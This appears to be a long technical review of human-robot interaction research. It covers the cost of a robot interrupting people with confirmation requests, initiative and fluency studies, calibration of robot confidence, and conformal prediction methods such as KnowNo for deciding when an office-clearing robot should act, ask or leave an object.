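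These measures don't always match people's impressions. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, showed online participants videos of a person working with a robot arm and asked them to rate the team. About 50 people watched each set of three videos. Most ratings hardly changed when the timing did. The clearest effect was that viewers rated the team as more fluent when simultaneous activity rose from 28% to 49% of the task and the time when both partners were idle fell from 5% to 3%. Because both measures changed together, the experiment can't show which one viewers noticed. Reducing the person's idle time from 86% to 73% didn't change how fluent the team seemed.

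People who do the task themselves may care more about their own waiting. In *Physiological Indicators of Fluency and Engagement* (2023), 24 people sorted materials with a robot, either taking turns or working at the same time. The participants found working at the same time more fluent and engaging, mainly because they spent less time idle.

For a robot that clears tables around people with other jobs, robot idle time is a useful measure because it shows how much waiting the robot could fill with other work. Human idle time is the wrong measure because the owner of the papers keeps typing while the robot waits for an answer, so it stays near zero however many objects the robot asks about. It also misses the interruption, since someone answering a question isn't idle.

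To measure the demand on the person, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, propose robot attention demand, the share of a user's attention that goes into instructing the robot. In the round where the robot asks about six objects and waits, the exchanges take up 2% of the time, or 8% with the resumption lags. The robot is idle for 20% of the same round, so an evaluator couldn't work out the demand on the person from the robot's idle time, or the reverse.

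### Who starts the robot's actions

Several experiments measure how these times change when people have to start the robot's actions themselves. In *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues (2016) had 18 people prepare food trays with a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The person and the robot worked on opposite sides of a table, and each had an area the other was not allowed to enter. One task involved placing four objects and the other six.

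Each participant did both tasks under three conditions. In one, the robot did nothing until the person said, "Robot, can you help me?" In another, it predicted the next steps and helped only when an expected step didn't happen in time. In the third, it helped whenever it could do something that didn't conflict with what the person was doing.

| When the robot helps | Robot's actions, four-object task | Robot's actions, six-object task | People who ranked it first | People who ranked it last |
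|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the person asks | about half of the total | about half of the total | 4 | 3 |
| When it detects difficulty | 1.17 | 1.56 | 1 | 14 |
| Whenever it can | 2.17 | 3.00 | 13 | 1 |

Both tasks took significantly longer when people had to ask for help than when the robot helped whenever it could (p < 0.05). The six-object task also took longer when people had to ask than when the robot waited for signs of difficulty (p < 0.005). The evidence for the four-object task is weaker, because a test across all three conditions found no significant difference in completion time (p = 0.12). Human idle time was also significantly higher when people had to ask than when the robot helped whenever it could, and in the six-object task it was higher than when the robot waited for signs of difficulty.

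Some of the extra time came from how people used the robot. One participant had it do every action in one task, and two had it do everything it could in the other, although it moved objects much more slowly than they did. The robot that helped whenever it could was idle less than the one that waited for difficulty, but it finished the tasks little or no sooner, possibly also because it was slow. Keeping a robot busy shortens a task only if its work would otherwise delay completion.

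When asked directly, 12 of the 18 participants said they preferred to let the robot take the initiative and 6 preferred to control it. But they rated the quality of the interaction about equally high whether they asked for help or the robot helped whenever it could. They rated the robot lower when it waited for difficulty before helping, and some called it "lazy" or "hesitant".

Baraglia and colleagues tested who takes the initiative, but their robot never chose an action and then asked permission to carry it out. People who have to ask for help may also hesitate before speaking, a delay that has no counterpart in a confirmation request. *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) measured this hesitation in an assembly task that took 26 minutes on average. After realizing they needed help, people took an average of 2.1 minutes to ask for it.

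*Preferred Interaction Styles for Human-Robot Collaboration Vary Over Tasks* (2018) found a similar pattern when 10 people built a block bridge with a PR2. The task took 60 seconds when the robot worked ahead whenever it could and 64 when it did only the next available step. It took 83 seconds when people had to request help, 84 when they had to name the block, and 118 when the robot waited for signs of difficulty. The same paper reports that Munzer, Mollard and Lopes (2017) compared a semi-autonomous robot with one that people instructed during toolbox assembly. People preferred the semi-autonomous robot and wanted it to have even more autonomy.

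That preference depends on the task, however. In a second experiment with 12 people, the robot that acted on its own was again the fastest on average in all four tasks. Eight people preferred it for sorting blocks, but only three did for a task in which the person and robot had to place blocks at the same time to keep a structure balanced. Seven preferred to give the commands in that task, even though this was slower on average, because they wanted more control.

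### Giving the robot authority over the schedule

The Lego experiment by Gombolay and colleagues is about a different decision, who assigns the work. The team consisted of the participant, a PR2 that fetched kits, and a human assistant. In one condition the robot assigned all the tasks, in another participants chose their own and the robot assigned the rest, and in a third participants assigned everything. The robot decided the order of the tasks in all three.

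| Who assigned the tasks | Scheduling | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |
| Participant and robot | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |

Giving participants full authority added 347 seconds, of which 285 came before assembly began. Timing only the assembly would have missed 82% of the delay. Studies of confirmation requests can also miss part of the delay if timing starts when the robot first touches an object.

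The size of the delay doesn't apply to confirmation requests, since planning work for three is much harder than answering yes or no. Participants also made each kind of plan only once and might have become faster with practice.

Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the tasks, although Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to prefer sharing the decision. Nobody had told participants how long their rounds took, and they did not clearly prefer the conditions in which they were less idle (r = 0.125, p = 0.367). Not everyone was happy to give up control, and one participant wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Others suggested that the robot should assign tasks but let people override it. In an office, this would mean that the robot notifies people instead of asking them to confirm, which avoids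 the wait for an answer but gives weaker protection.

### Asking first compared with acting at once

None of these experiments compares a robot that asks permission before a routine action with the same robot acting immediately. Searches for work from 2025 and 2026 found no such comparison either, although one may exist.

*Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment on initiative. Eighteen people built a tower of coloured bricks from memory, either alone, with a small mobile robot that helped on request, or with one that brought bricks and pointed out errors unprompted. They were fastest alone, probably because getting help meant waiting for the robot to move. Completion times for the two kinds of help didn't differ significantly (p = 0.47). An operator secretly controlled the robot, so it may have responded to spoken requests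 faster and more reliably than an autonomous robot would.

Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the robot that helped unprompted. According to Arreghini and colleagues, this contrasts with a 2017 paper by Baraglia and co-authors, in which most people wanted to control when the robot helped. But the result agrees with the 2016 results, in which 13 of 18 participants gave first place to the robot that helped whenever it could.

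Other recent studies address related problems. *Learning to Assist* (2026) tests robots that help without explicit requests and aims to keep them from starting too early, a mistake that a confirmation request could catch. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), some participants write requests for help with tasks that have already gone wrong, and others act on those requests.

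The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a contest in which robots performed tasks in a mock disaster. According to a review cited by Gombolay and colleagues, the most common strategy was for a supervisor to review and approve a small set of actions at each step. These supervisors were there to run the robots, so their response times would be a poor guide to those of office workers who are busy with something else.

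The nearest experimental evidence may be the third experiment in *Preferred Interaction Styles for Human-Robot Collaboration Vary Over Tasks*. It compared an autonomous robot with a version that also told people what to do next and asked them to say when to go ahead before it placed a block jointly with them. Ten people took part, and all four tasks took significantly longer with the talking version. But only the balancing task involved joint placement, so waiting for a go-ahead can't explain the delay in the other three.

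## Measuring what an interruption costs the person

In the worked example, a question takes 20 seconds of the person's time, 5 for the exchange and 15 to get back to work. The 15 seconds are the largest part, but the robot's log doesn't record them. If the other assumptions hold, asking about the loose papers is best whenever a question takes less than 52 seconds, and asking about the mug is best only when it takes less than 9. An office can therefore use any estimate between 9 and 52 seconds and get the same decisions as with 20.

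Researchers have timed how long people take to resume work after an interruption, counted their mistakes, tested them on a second task, and asked them to rate the interruption or put a price on it. The results often disagree, partly because each method leaves out something that another includes.

### How long people take to resume

The resumption lag is the most direct measure. An evaluator times the gap between the end of the interruption and the person's first correct action in the earlier task, then subtracts the usual gap between that person's actions so that ordinary pauses don't count as part of the interruption.

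Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, offer an explanation of why resuming takes time. A goal in their model is an intention, such as finishing a sentence or clicking a particular button. Each goal in memory has a level of activation, and the most active one directs what the person does. Old goals fade gradually, so a goal has to be more active than these leftovers to stay in control. Activation depends on how often the person has called the goal to mind (n) and how many seconds have passed since they formed it (T):

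activation = ln(n / √T)

Under the model's assumptions, someone concentrating on a goal can call it to mind about ten times a second. Two seconds of concentration gives 20 such recalls (n = 20) and an activation of 2.65. If the person then answers a robot and doesn't think about the goal, activation falls to 1.45 after 20 seconds and 0.93 after 60. More than two thirds of the 60-second decline comes in the first 20 seconds, so the equation implies that longer interruptions make resuming slower, but each extra second adds less delay.

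A goal that newer ones have displaced also needs a cue to bring it back. The cue works only if the person thought of it together with the goal before the interruption and sees or hears it again afterwards. For example, the cue can be a cursor at the end of a half-written sentence. Someone who has to walk to a table to answer the robot loses sight of the cursor for a while, so it may be better to show them a picture of the table instead. Trafton and Harrison (2023), in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, have since applied the theory to how people remember to do something later.

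*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) tested the predictions about length and difficulty. Students programmed a simulated video recorder on a computer. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared and another task took its place, usually following a moving aeroplane with the mouse. In the first experiment, 12 students took an average of 1.55 seconds to make their next click after an interruption, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks without one, a loss of 0.6 seconds per interruption.

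The second experiment varied the length of the interruption from 3 to 58 seconds. The third, with 36 students, compared the aeroplane task with a blank screen and with a harder task. In the harder task, students heard a letter every 1.6 seconds and had to judge whether it came before or after the previous one in the alphabet. The first three lags in the table come from the curve that Monk and colleagues fitted to the second experiment's results, and the rest are averages from the third.

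| Interruption | Resumption lag | Wrong next step |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, 3 s | 1.24 s | 2% |
| Aeroplane, 13 s | 1.52 s | 5% |
| Aeroplane, 58 s | 1.80 s | 10% |
| Blank screen, 3 to 13 s | 1.32 s | 2% |
| Aeroplane, 3 to 13 s | 1.61 s | 1% |
| Letters, 3 to 13 s | 1.79 s | 6% |

Each extra second of interruption added most to the lag before people resumed their task at the start, and the effect began to level off somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds. Length also had more effect when the interruption was harder. Each extra second added about 39 milliseconds to the lag after the letter task and 11 after a blank screen, presumably because people could use the blank screen to rehearse their next step. The effect of length wasn't statistically significant for the aeroplane task in the third experiment, though it had been in the first two. Hodgetts and Jones also found slower resumption after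 longer and more complex interruptions in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, which used an on-screen puzzle.

This suggests that a robot's question disrupts a person less if they can answer it at a glance than if they have to think about it, even if both exchanges last equally long. The size of the effect is harder to apply to robots. If an office worker lost only 0.6 seconds after a 5-second exchange, the interruption would take 5.6 seconds of their time, and the robot should ask about the mug.

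The lag is probably longer in an office, where someone drafting a difficult paragraph has more to reconstruct. The students only had to remember which button came next, and the computer put the cursor back where they had left it. They also knew that another interruption was coming within seconds, so they may have prepared for it. The lag also covers only the time to the first action, and *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance* (Monk, 2004) found that interruptions kept affecting performance after people had resumed. So 0.6 seconds is probably too low for office work, but none of these experiments shows that 15 seconds is right.

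Timing the whole task can hide the loss completely. Between interruptions, the students in the first experiment clicked about every 0.51 seconds, nearly twice as fast as when they worked undisturbed. People who hurry like this can finish on time, or even early, while still losing time at each interruption. The hurrying also makes the measured loss depend on the baseline. Each interruption lost the students about a second compared with their faster pace, but 0.6 seconds compared with their undisturbed pace. Monk and colleagues think coarse measures are one reason several earlier experiments found no effect of interruption length. Another is that those experiments often used interruptions of 30 seconds or more, by which point the loss barely grows with length.

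### Mistakes and second tasks

Somebody can return to work quickly and do the wrong thing. Monk and colleagues left wrong steps out of their resumption lags, as an evaluator usually should, but the lag therefore doesn't measure the time people spend on mistakes. In an office, that time can be longer than the lag itself. For example, a colleague may need an hour to find a skipped row in a spreadsheet.

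Errors are rare, so comparing error rates takes many observations. To distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 6% with 80% probability, an evaluator would need roughly 400 resumptions under each condition. An office robot that asks six questions a round would need about 67 rounds for each condition. Error counts are therefore more useful in a laboratory, or for work in which mistakes are common or already recorded.

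Much work doesn't produce a log of clicks, so it's hard to see when someone has resumed it after an interruption. To test whether a robot's question competes for attention, researchers can instead give people a second task and see whether they do it worse when the robot interrupts. This method can miss losses that people make up for through extra effort, and it can't detect a difference if the second task is so easy or so hard that everybody gets about the same score.

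### A robot that asks people where they are going

*Exploring the cost of interruptions in human robot teaming*, by Mannem, Macke and colleagues, used this method with a physical robot. Thirty students aged 18 to 22 each walked across an 8-metre square to one of four stations while trying to remember ten words, such as the names of cities. At the station they wrote down the words they remembered. Each station required a pen of a different colour, which the robot was supposed to fetch. A hidden operator controlled the robot, but the students believed it was reacting to them.

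Each student did one round without a question and then fifteen with one, for a total of 450 rounds with questions. The robot asked its question at the start or in the middle of the walk, from 1.2, 3, 4.2 or 5 metres away. Each station was identified by three shapes. The robot either named all three and asked whether the student was going to that station, asked whether the student's station had one particular shape, or asked "What station are you going to?"

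| Rounds | Share of words recalled | Rated helpfulness | Rated distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | .753 | | |
| From 1.2 m | .749 | lower | no clear difference |
| From 3 m | .756 | lower | no clear difference |
| From 4.2 m | .754 | lower | no clear difference |
| From 5 m | .758 | lower | higher |
| At the start | .758 | lower | no clear difference |
| In the middle | .752 | lower | no clear difference |
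| Full station name | .757 | lower | no clear difference |
| One shape | .749 | lower | no clear difference |
| Open question | .754 | lower | higher |

The ratings are relative to the round without a question. Recall fell by at most .004, or one word in 250. One of the 27 comparisons of memory scores showed a significant loss, with students writing down slightly more wrong words when the robot asked from 5 metres. Chance alone would produce about one such result in that many comparisons.

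Yet the students rated the robot as significantly less helpful in every condition where it asked (p < 0.01). They rated it as clearly more distracting only when it asked from 5 metres or asked the open question. Their comfort didn't change significantly. The ratings often differed by less than one point on a five-point scale, which Mannem and colleagues attributed to the exchanges lasting only about 5 seconds.

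*Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that a robot's questions harm both people's performance and their opinion of the robot. The results support only the effect on opinion, though they don't rule out harm to performance. Each person had only one round without a question, so the baseline is uncertain, and the reported variances suggest the experiment could have missed a loss of about half a word in ten. The test could still detect some differences, since recall varied significantly between word lists, with chemical elements and technology companies the hardest to remember.

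Mannem and colleagues also report an accuracy figure that combines forgotten and wrongly added words, but its values (.51 to .56) are too low to be compatible with the recall and precision figures, so some of these figures are apparently wrong. The conclusion about memory would be the same whichever they are, because accuracy didn't fall significantly with questions either.

A larger problem is that the round without a question always came first. Mannem and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have been more alert then, which would make the later questions look more harmful than they were. Practice, which made people faster in the Lego experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, would make the questions look less harmful. The data can't show whether the two effects cancelled out.

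The ratings are also a problem because three of the four statements students rated described something that hadn't happened in the first round, when there was no question and no information to convey. The helpfulness score averaged agreement with "Overall, my teammate was helpful" and with a statement that the information the student gave had been effective. The distraction score combined a statement that the question had been distracting with one about how easy it was to convey the information. It also isn't clear that the robot took part in the first round, since the paper describes adding it only for the fifteen rounds that followed. The comparison with silence is therefore weaker than it looks from the p-values.

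Comparisons between different kinds of question avoid this, but some of the results have other possible explanations. All the questions at the start came from 1.2 metres, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of timing and distance. The robot spoke at the same volume at every distance, and people sometimes talked in the background, so the students may have found the questions from 5 metres distracting because they were hard to hear. Mannem and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask while it is close by, even if the question may be unnecessary. This would be risky advice for an office robot, because each unnecessary exchange still takes at least 5 seconds.

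The robot also fetched the right pen whatever the student answered. A question that doesn't affect the outcome is just a nuisance to the student, so marking the robot down for it seems reasonable. If a confirmation request had a visible benefit, such as saving somebody's notes, people might rate the robot as more helpful than one that never asks. The experiment therefore shows how people react to questions that appear pointless, which is useful to know because most answers to an office robot will be "yes" and leave its plan unchanged.

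### Why screens show losses that the walk did not

Computer-based experiments often find that interruptions slow people down. Terashima and colleagues describe one by Bailey and co-authors in which mid-task interruptions led to longer completion times, more errors and more anxiety than interruptions at natural breaks. The walking experiment's setup explains much of the difference between its results and these. It is also the only one of these experiments with a physical task, so it is weak evidence that interruptions affect physical work less.

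A metronome set the pace of the walk at one square every 5 seconds, so a question that made people lose their place could not make them arrive late, and the experiment could not detect lost time. The students programming a video recorder worked at their own speed, and the computer timed every click to the millisecond. This timing could easily detect a loss of 0.6 seconds, which a word count at the end of a walk would have missed.

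The tasks also made different demands on memory. The recorder vanished during each interruption, while the walkers could still see the room and the stations. Telling the robot where they were going may even have reminded them of their destination. They had already studied the words for 30 seconds, they knew which category the words belonged to, and the robot spoke to them only once per round. After such a small disruption, they could have lost a second or so without forgetting any words, so the two sets of results are compatible.

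The person's task probably matters more than whether a robot or a computer interrupts it. The owner of the papers is typing when the robot stops beside the table, so her work resembles the screen experiments more than the walk. The walk may be the better guide for a warehouse worker carrying boxes along a marked route.

### Ratings and prices

Ratings measure annoyance and effort, which timing does not. Someone who hurries to make up for an interruption may report strain even if they lose no time. Fluegel (2020) recorded both how long students took to resume entering numbers from patient charts after an interruption and how mentally demanding they found the work.

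A rating can also reflect things other than the interruption. Terashima and colleagues gave diners in a mock restaurant a button to press when a robot waiter made a mistake. The diners used it only 8 times in 50 tasks, but their average anxiety was 2.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 in a different group without the button. Terashima and colleagues suggest that just being able to correct the robot reassured people. But the robot also completed 70% of the tasks without anyone's help in the group with the button, compared with 55% in the group without it, so the diners with the button may have been calmer because they saw fewer mistakes.

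Ratings also can't go into a rule that compares seconds, because a distraction score of 3 out of 5 isn't a length of time. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible instead asked people what they would pay to avoid being disturbed. Their system recorded video of office workers and logged their computer activity. The workers later watched the video and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. They could give each level a price in dollars for each kind of interruption, such as a phone call or an alert on the screen.

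The system then estimated how likely each state was at a given moment and averaged the prices:

expected cost = sum over all states of (probability of the state × price in that state)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the owner of the papers is absorbed in her work and would pay $1.00 to avoid a question, and a 40% chance that she is between tasks and would pay 10 cents. The expected cost is then 64 cents. If an hour of her time is worth $36, a second is worth a cent, and the question costs her the equivalent of 64 seconds. (These figures are also assumptions.)

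A price can include everything a person dislikes about an interruption, and it differs between busy and quiet moments. But people may name a higher price when they don't have to pay it, and nobody in these studies did. A well-paid manager may also name a higher price than an equally annoyed assistant, so the robot would direct more of its questions to the assistant unless the office corrected for the difference. *Bayesphone* used the same kind of price for a ringing phone. An office could borrow the method but not the amounts, because a robot at the next table is a different disturbance.

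People also differ a lot. A model trained on one of Horvitz and Apacible's subjects correctly identified the cost level for 73% of that person's held-out moments, and another subject's model did so for 64%. Swapping the two models lowered accuracy to 28% and 32%, worse than always guessing the person's most common level. With so few subjects the result is tentative, but it suggests that an office should collect prices from several of the people who will answer the robot's requests.

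Asking people at the time avoids relying on their memory. In *BusyBody*, Horvitz, Koch and Apacible had a program ask computer users at intervals how interruptible they were. But each question is also an interruption, so an evaluator should ask sparingly and exclude the minutes just after each question from any measurement of the robot.

### From measurements to seconds

An evaluator needs a version of the person's work with a countable output, such as entering records. The robot should be present throughout but ask for confirmation only in some periods, with the order randomized. Some of its plans should be wrong, so that the person's answers affect the outcome. The periods should include times of high and low interruptibility, which the robot in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment tried to predict. They should also be long enough to show whether approval fatigue changes the results.

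For the decision rule, the evaluator can then add up three amounts:

interruption cost = exchange + work time lost afterwards + (extra errors per request × time to correct one)

The evaluator should measure the work lost after each exchange over a fixed window, such as two minutes. Suppose a worker normally enters 12 records in two minutes but averages 11 after a question. She has lost one record, or 10 seconds of work. That loss already includes the resumption lag, the time she takes to get back to her task, so the evaluator shouldn't add the lag again. The evaluator should still record the lag separately, because it varies less than output over two minutes and shows sooner whether a simpler question helps.

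If the exchange takes 5 seconds and every 100 requests lead to 3 extra errors that each take 100 seconds to correct, the total is 5 + 10 + 3 = 18 seconds. This is between the limits of 9 and 52 seconds, so the robot should still ask about the papers and leave the mug. If the loss varies between requests with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, an average over 45 requests will usually be within 9 seconds of the true figure, which is just precise enough to settle both choices. The requests should be spread over several people, because 45 measurements from one person would mainly show how interruptions affect that person.

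The evaluator should report ratings and prices next to this figure without adding them to it. A price probably already includes the lost time, so adding the two would count that time twice. It is better to rerun the decision rule with the price in place of the measured seconds. With 18 measured seconds for the interruption and 5 for the robot's waiting time, asking about the papers is worth 34 seconds. With the 64 seconds from the owner's stated price in place of the 18, asking is worth −12 seconds, and the robot should leave the papers where they are.

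More timing measurements won't resolve this disagreement between the two results, because the office has to decide how much weight to give people's dislike of being interrupted. It may be able to avoid the conflict by having the robot ask when the owner would pay only 10 cents to be left alone. At those moments, asking is worth 42 seconds even when the interruption is valued at her own price.

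## Estimating how likely the robot is to be wrong

The decision rule requires p, the chance that people don't want an action. A robot's software often produces a confidence for each action it considers, but this number measures how strongly the software favours one output over the others, which may have little to do with how often the action turns out to be right. Subtracting the confidence from 1 gives a usable p only if the confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches the observed frequencies. For example, if the robot is 90% confident about clearing each of a set of objects, people should want about 90% of them cleared.

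### Comparing confidence with outcomes

To check calibration, an evaluator can record the robot's estimate for many objects, ask the owners whether they wanted each one cleared, and group the answers by estimate. The results for 1,000 objects might look like this (all figures are assumptions):

| Robot's estimate of p | Objects | Clearing was unwanted | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 400 | 20 | 5% |
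| 5% | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| 20% | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| 50% | 100 | 45 | 45% |

The *expected calibration error*, a common summary measure, is the average gap between the estimate and the observed share, weighted by the number of objects. Here it is 4.8 percentage points. This figure doesn't show that only the first row leads to a wrong decision, and only for papers. The robot should clear a cup in that row whether p is 0.5% or 5%. But the limit for clearing papers unasked is 0.7%, so a robot that estimates 0.5% when the observed share is 5% would clear stacks it should have asked about. An evaluator should therefore check estimates near the decision rule's thresholds most carefully.

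The simplest correction is to replace each estimate with the observed share of unwanted clearings, so that 0.5% becomes 5%, and then test the corrected figures on new objects. Very low probabilities take the most data to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.7% of clearings are unwanted, the evaluator needs about 430 cases with no mistakes. The sample should also include objects the robot would have cleared without asking, because answers to the robot's questions don't reveal when it was confident and wrong.

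A robot's estimates need to distinguish risky cases from safe ones as well as be calibrated. A robot that gives every stack of papers a p of 5% is perfectly calibrated if people still need 5% of the stacks, but it has to ask about every one. Suppose a better robot could tell that 90% of the stacks have a p of 0.5% and the rest have a p of 45.5%. It would ask only about the rest, and the average value per stack would rise from 32 to 38 seconds. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probabilities and what happened, reflects both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart.

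It is hard to get a graded measure of confidence from a language model. Some models don't provide the probabilities behind their answers, so developers ask the same question several times and count the votes. When Derner had six configurations of small language models classify instructions ten times each, all ten answers agreed for 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the configuration. A unanimous vote doesn't show how much probability to reserve for the other answers. Derner's formula reserves some by adding a small constant to the count for each of the four possible classes (clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe). With a constant of 0.1, ten votes for "clear" give a probability of 97%, and his gate executes the instruction. With a constant of 0.5, they give 87.5%, and the gate triggers a question instead.

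Derner fitted the constant to labelled data, but for two of the six configurations it came out slightly too high, and a gate that used only the votes never let the robot execute a clear instruction. Combining the votes with the model's graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk improved the average Brier score from 0.189 to 0.165.

### What a "yes" can settle

A robot can be wrong about what the person wants, what it sees, or whether it can carry out the action. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) separates perception errors from decision errors because they need different remedies and a failure alone doesn't show which one caused it. The distinction also matters when a robot asks permission, since the person's answer may not rule out every kind of error. If a robot asks to clear away some documents and their owner says "yes", she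 confirms that she has finished with them. She may not know that the robot has mistaken a signed contract for a printout, and she cannot tell whether its gripper will scatter the pages.

Suppose the 5% risk of a mistake with the papers is made up of 3 percentage points for papers the owner still needs, 1 for papers the robot misidentifies and 1 for papers it damages, and that each mistake takes an hour to fix. If the owner considers only whether she still needs the papers, she catches 60% of the mistakes. Asking her is then worth −40 seconds instead of 32, and the robot should leave the papers alone. A photograph of the stack might let her catch the misidentified papers too, which would raise the catch rate to 80% and the value of asking to −4 seconds. If a better gripper also prevents the damage, asking is worth about 33 seconds.

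The designer should estimate the three risks separately where possible, because they call for different remedies. Asking a question reduces the risk of misreading the person, while a second look from another angle may do more to correct poor perception. If the robot often drops things, it needs practice or a different tool, and asking for confirmation won't help.

### Conformal prediction step by step

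Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns uncalibrated confidences into a set of candidates with a guaranteed error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with a language model. In the KnowNo system, the model writes four possible next steps, and the system labels them A to D and adds E for "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the system uses the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that step.

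The rest of the procedure works as follows:

1. Collect cases for which people have supplied the correct answer.
2. For each case, compute a *nonconformity score*, which is 1 minus the robot's confidence in the correct answer. A high score means that the robot gave the correct answer little weight.
3. Choose an error allowance, such as 10%, and sort the scores. With N cases and an allowance of ε, take the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
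4. In a new situation, keep every candidate whose confidence is at least 1 minus that score.
5. If exactly one candidate remains, do it. Otherwise ask.

With 99 cases and a 10% allowance, the position is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the designer takes the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.70. The robot then keeps every candidate with a confidence of at least 30%. In the office, the candidates could be "clear it" and "leave it". If the robot gives them 80% and 20%, only "clear it" remains, and the robot clears the object. If it gives them 65% and 35%, both remain, so it asks.

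*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains the position with an argument about ranks. If the new case is drawn in the same way as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no higher than the 90th smallest old score is therefore 90 in 100, or slightly more if there are ties. Whenever that happens, the correct answer is among the candidates the robot keeps. The argument holds even if the robot's confidences are inaccurate, but poor confidences leave more candidates in the set, so the robot asks more often.

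The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 cases the designer might have collected. The true rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so it could easily be 87% for a particular set. To guard against an unlucky set, Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter cut-off, chosen so the target would hold for 99% of such sets. Labelling 400 cases took them about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for multi-step tasks. For the multi-step tasks, they scored each sequence by its least confident correct step so that the allowance covered the whole task.

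### KnowNo's results

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a planner that never asked for help and with a simpler method that adds candidates, most confident first, until their combined confidence passes a threshold. They tuned the simpler method to produce correct plans as often as KnowNo did, to see which needed less help. In one task, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen put objects away or threw them out, with a target of 85%.

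| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | Never ask | 41% | 38% | never |
| Sorting food | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Kitchen | Never ask | 62% | 51% | never |
| Kitchen | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |

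KnowNo met its target for correct plans and asked less often than the simpler method. It still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials, which is too often for an office robot. In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the plan it chooses, and sometimes it couldn't.

The planner was PaLM 2-L, a language model from 2023, so the help rates are mainly of historical interest, but the method's response to a weaker model is likely to stay relevant for longer. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the planner needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that fewer candidates remain and the robot needs less help.

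### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over all cases. In ten rounds the office robot handles 600 objects, including 60 stacks of papers, of which about three are still in use. If it throws away all three, people lose three hours of work, but its error rate is 0.5%, far below a 10% allowance. Calibrating on papers alone doesn't help, because clearing every stack would still be wrong only 5% of the time. The method counts a lost cup of coffee and a lost set of meeting notes as one error each. With only two candidates, it also amounts to using the same confidence threshold for every object, the kind of rule that made the robot ask about the mug and clear the papers.

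The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the ones used for calibration. If the designer calibrates the robot in July, when half the desks are empty, the guarantee does not cover September. It also no longer applies after a software update that changes the robot's confidences.

Ren and colleagues also assume that people answer correctly. If the robot asks about half of its cases and people answer wrongly in a tenth of those, a success rate of 90% can fall to 85%. People also label the calibration cases, and careless labels put the cut-off in the wrong place.

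### Bringing in the loss

A robot can stay within an error limit set across all cases and still have a much higher error rate among the actions it takes without asking. If it acts without asking in a fifth of cases and all the errors occur there, a 10% limit allows half of those actions to be wrong. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for software that operates a phone, therefore limits the rate of harmful actions among those the software executes.

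A designer can also measure seconds lost instead of counting errors. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this extension, conformal risk control, which sets the cut-off so that the average loss stays below a chosen limit. The calculation has to allow for the next case being the worst one. With 99 calibration cases and a maximum loss of 3,600 seconds, this allowance adds 36 seconds per stack of papers to the estimated average loss. To keep the average loss below 25 seconds, the length of a question in the example, the designer would need at least 143 cases, and more if the robot made any mistakes on them.

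For most offices it is simpler to put a calibrated p into the decision rule with b, L and c. The estimate of p doesn't have to be very precise. The table assumes people have labelled 100 objects of each type and that the share of unwanted clearings matches the original figures.

| Object | Unwanted, out of 100 | 95% interval for p | Best choice | Range of p for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
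| Used paper cup | 2 | 0.2% to 7% | Act | below 14% |
| Half-full mug | 30 | 21% to 40% | Leave | above 14% |
| Loose papers | 5 | 1.6% to 11% | Ask | 0.7% to 58% |

Each interval lies within the range for its best choice, so 100 labelled cases per type are enough to settle all three decisions. If the office later decides that lost papers are ten times as bad, it can change L and reuse the existing labels. But the robot may then clear papers without asking only when p is below 0.07%, and confirming that p is that low would take over 4,000 cases.

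Derner's gate estimates the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and chooses the response with the lowest expected loss. With Derner's penalties, the gate executes an instruction only if the probability that it is clear exceeds the sum of 5 times the probability that it is ambiguous, 2 times the probability that it is infeasible, and 18 times the probability that it is unsafe. Raising the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction makes the gate ask more often but does not change which instructions it refuses.

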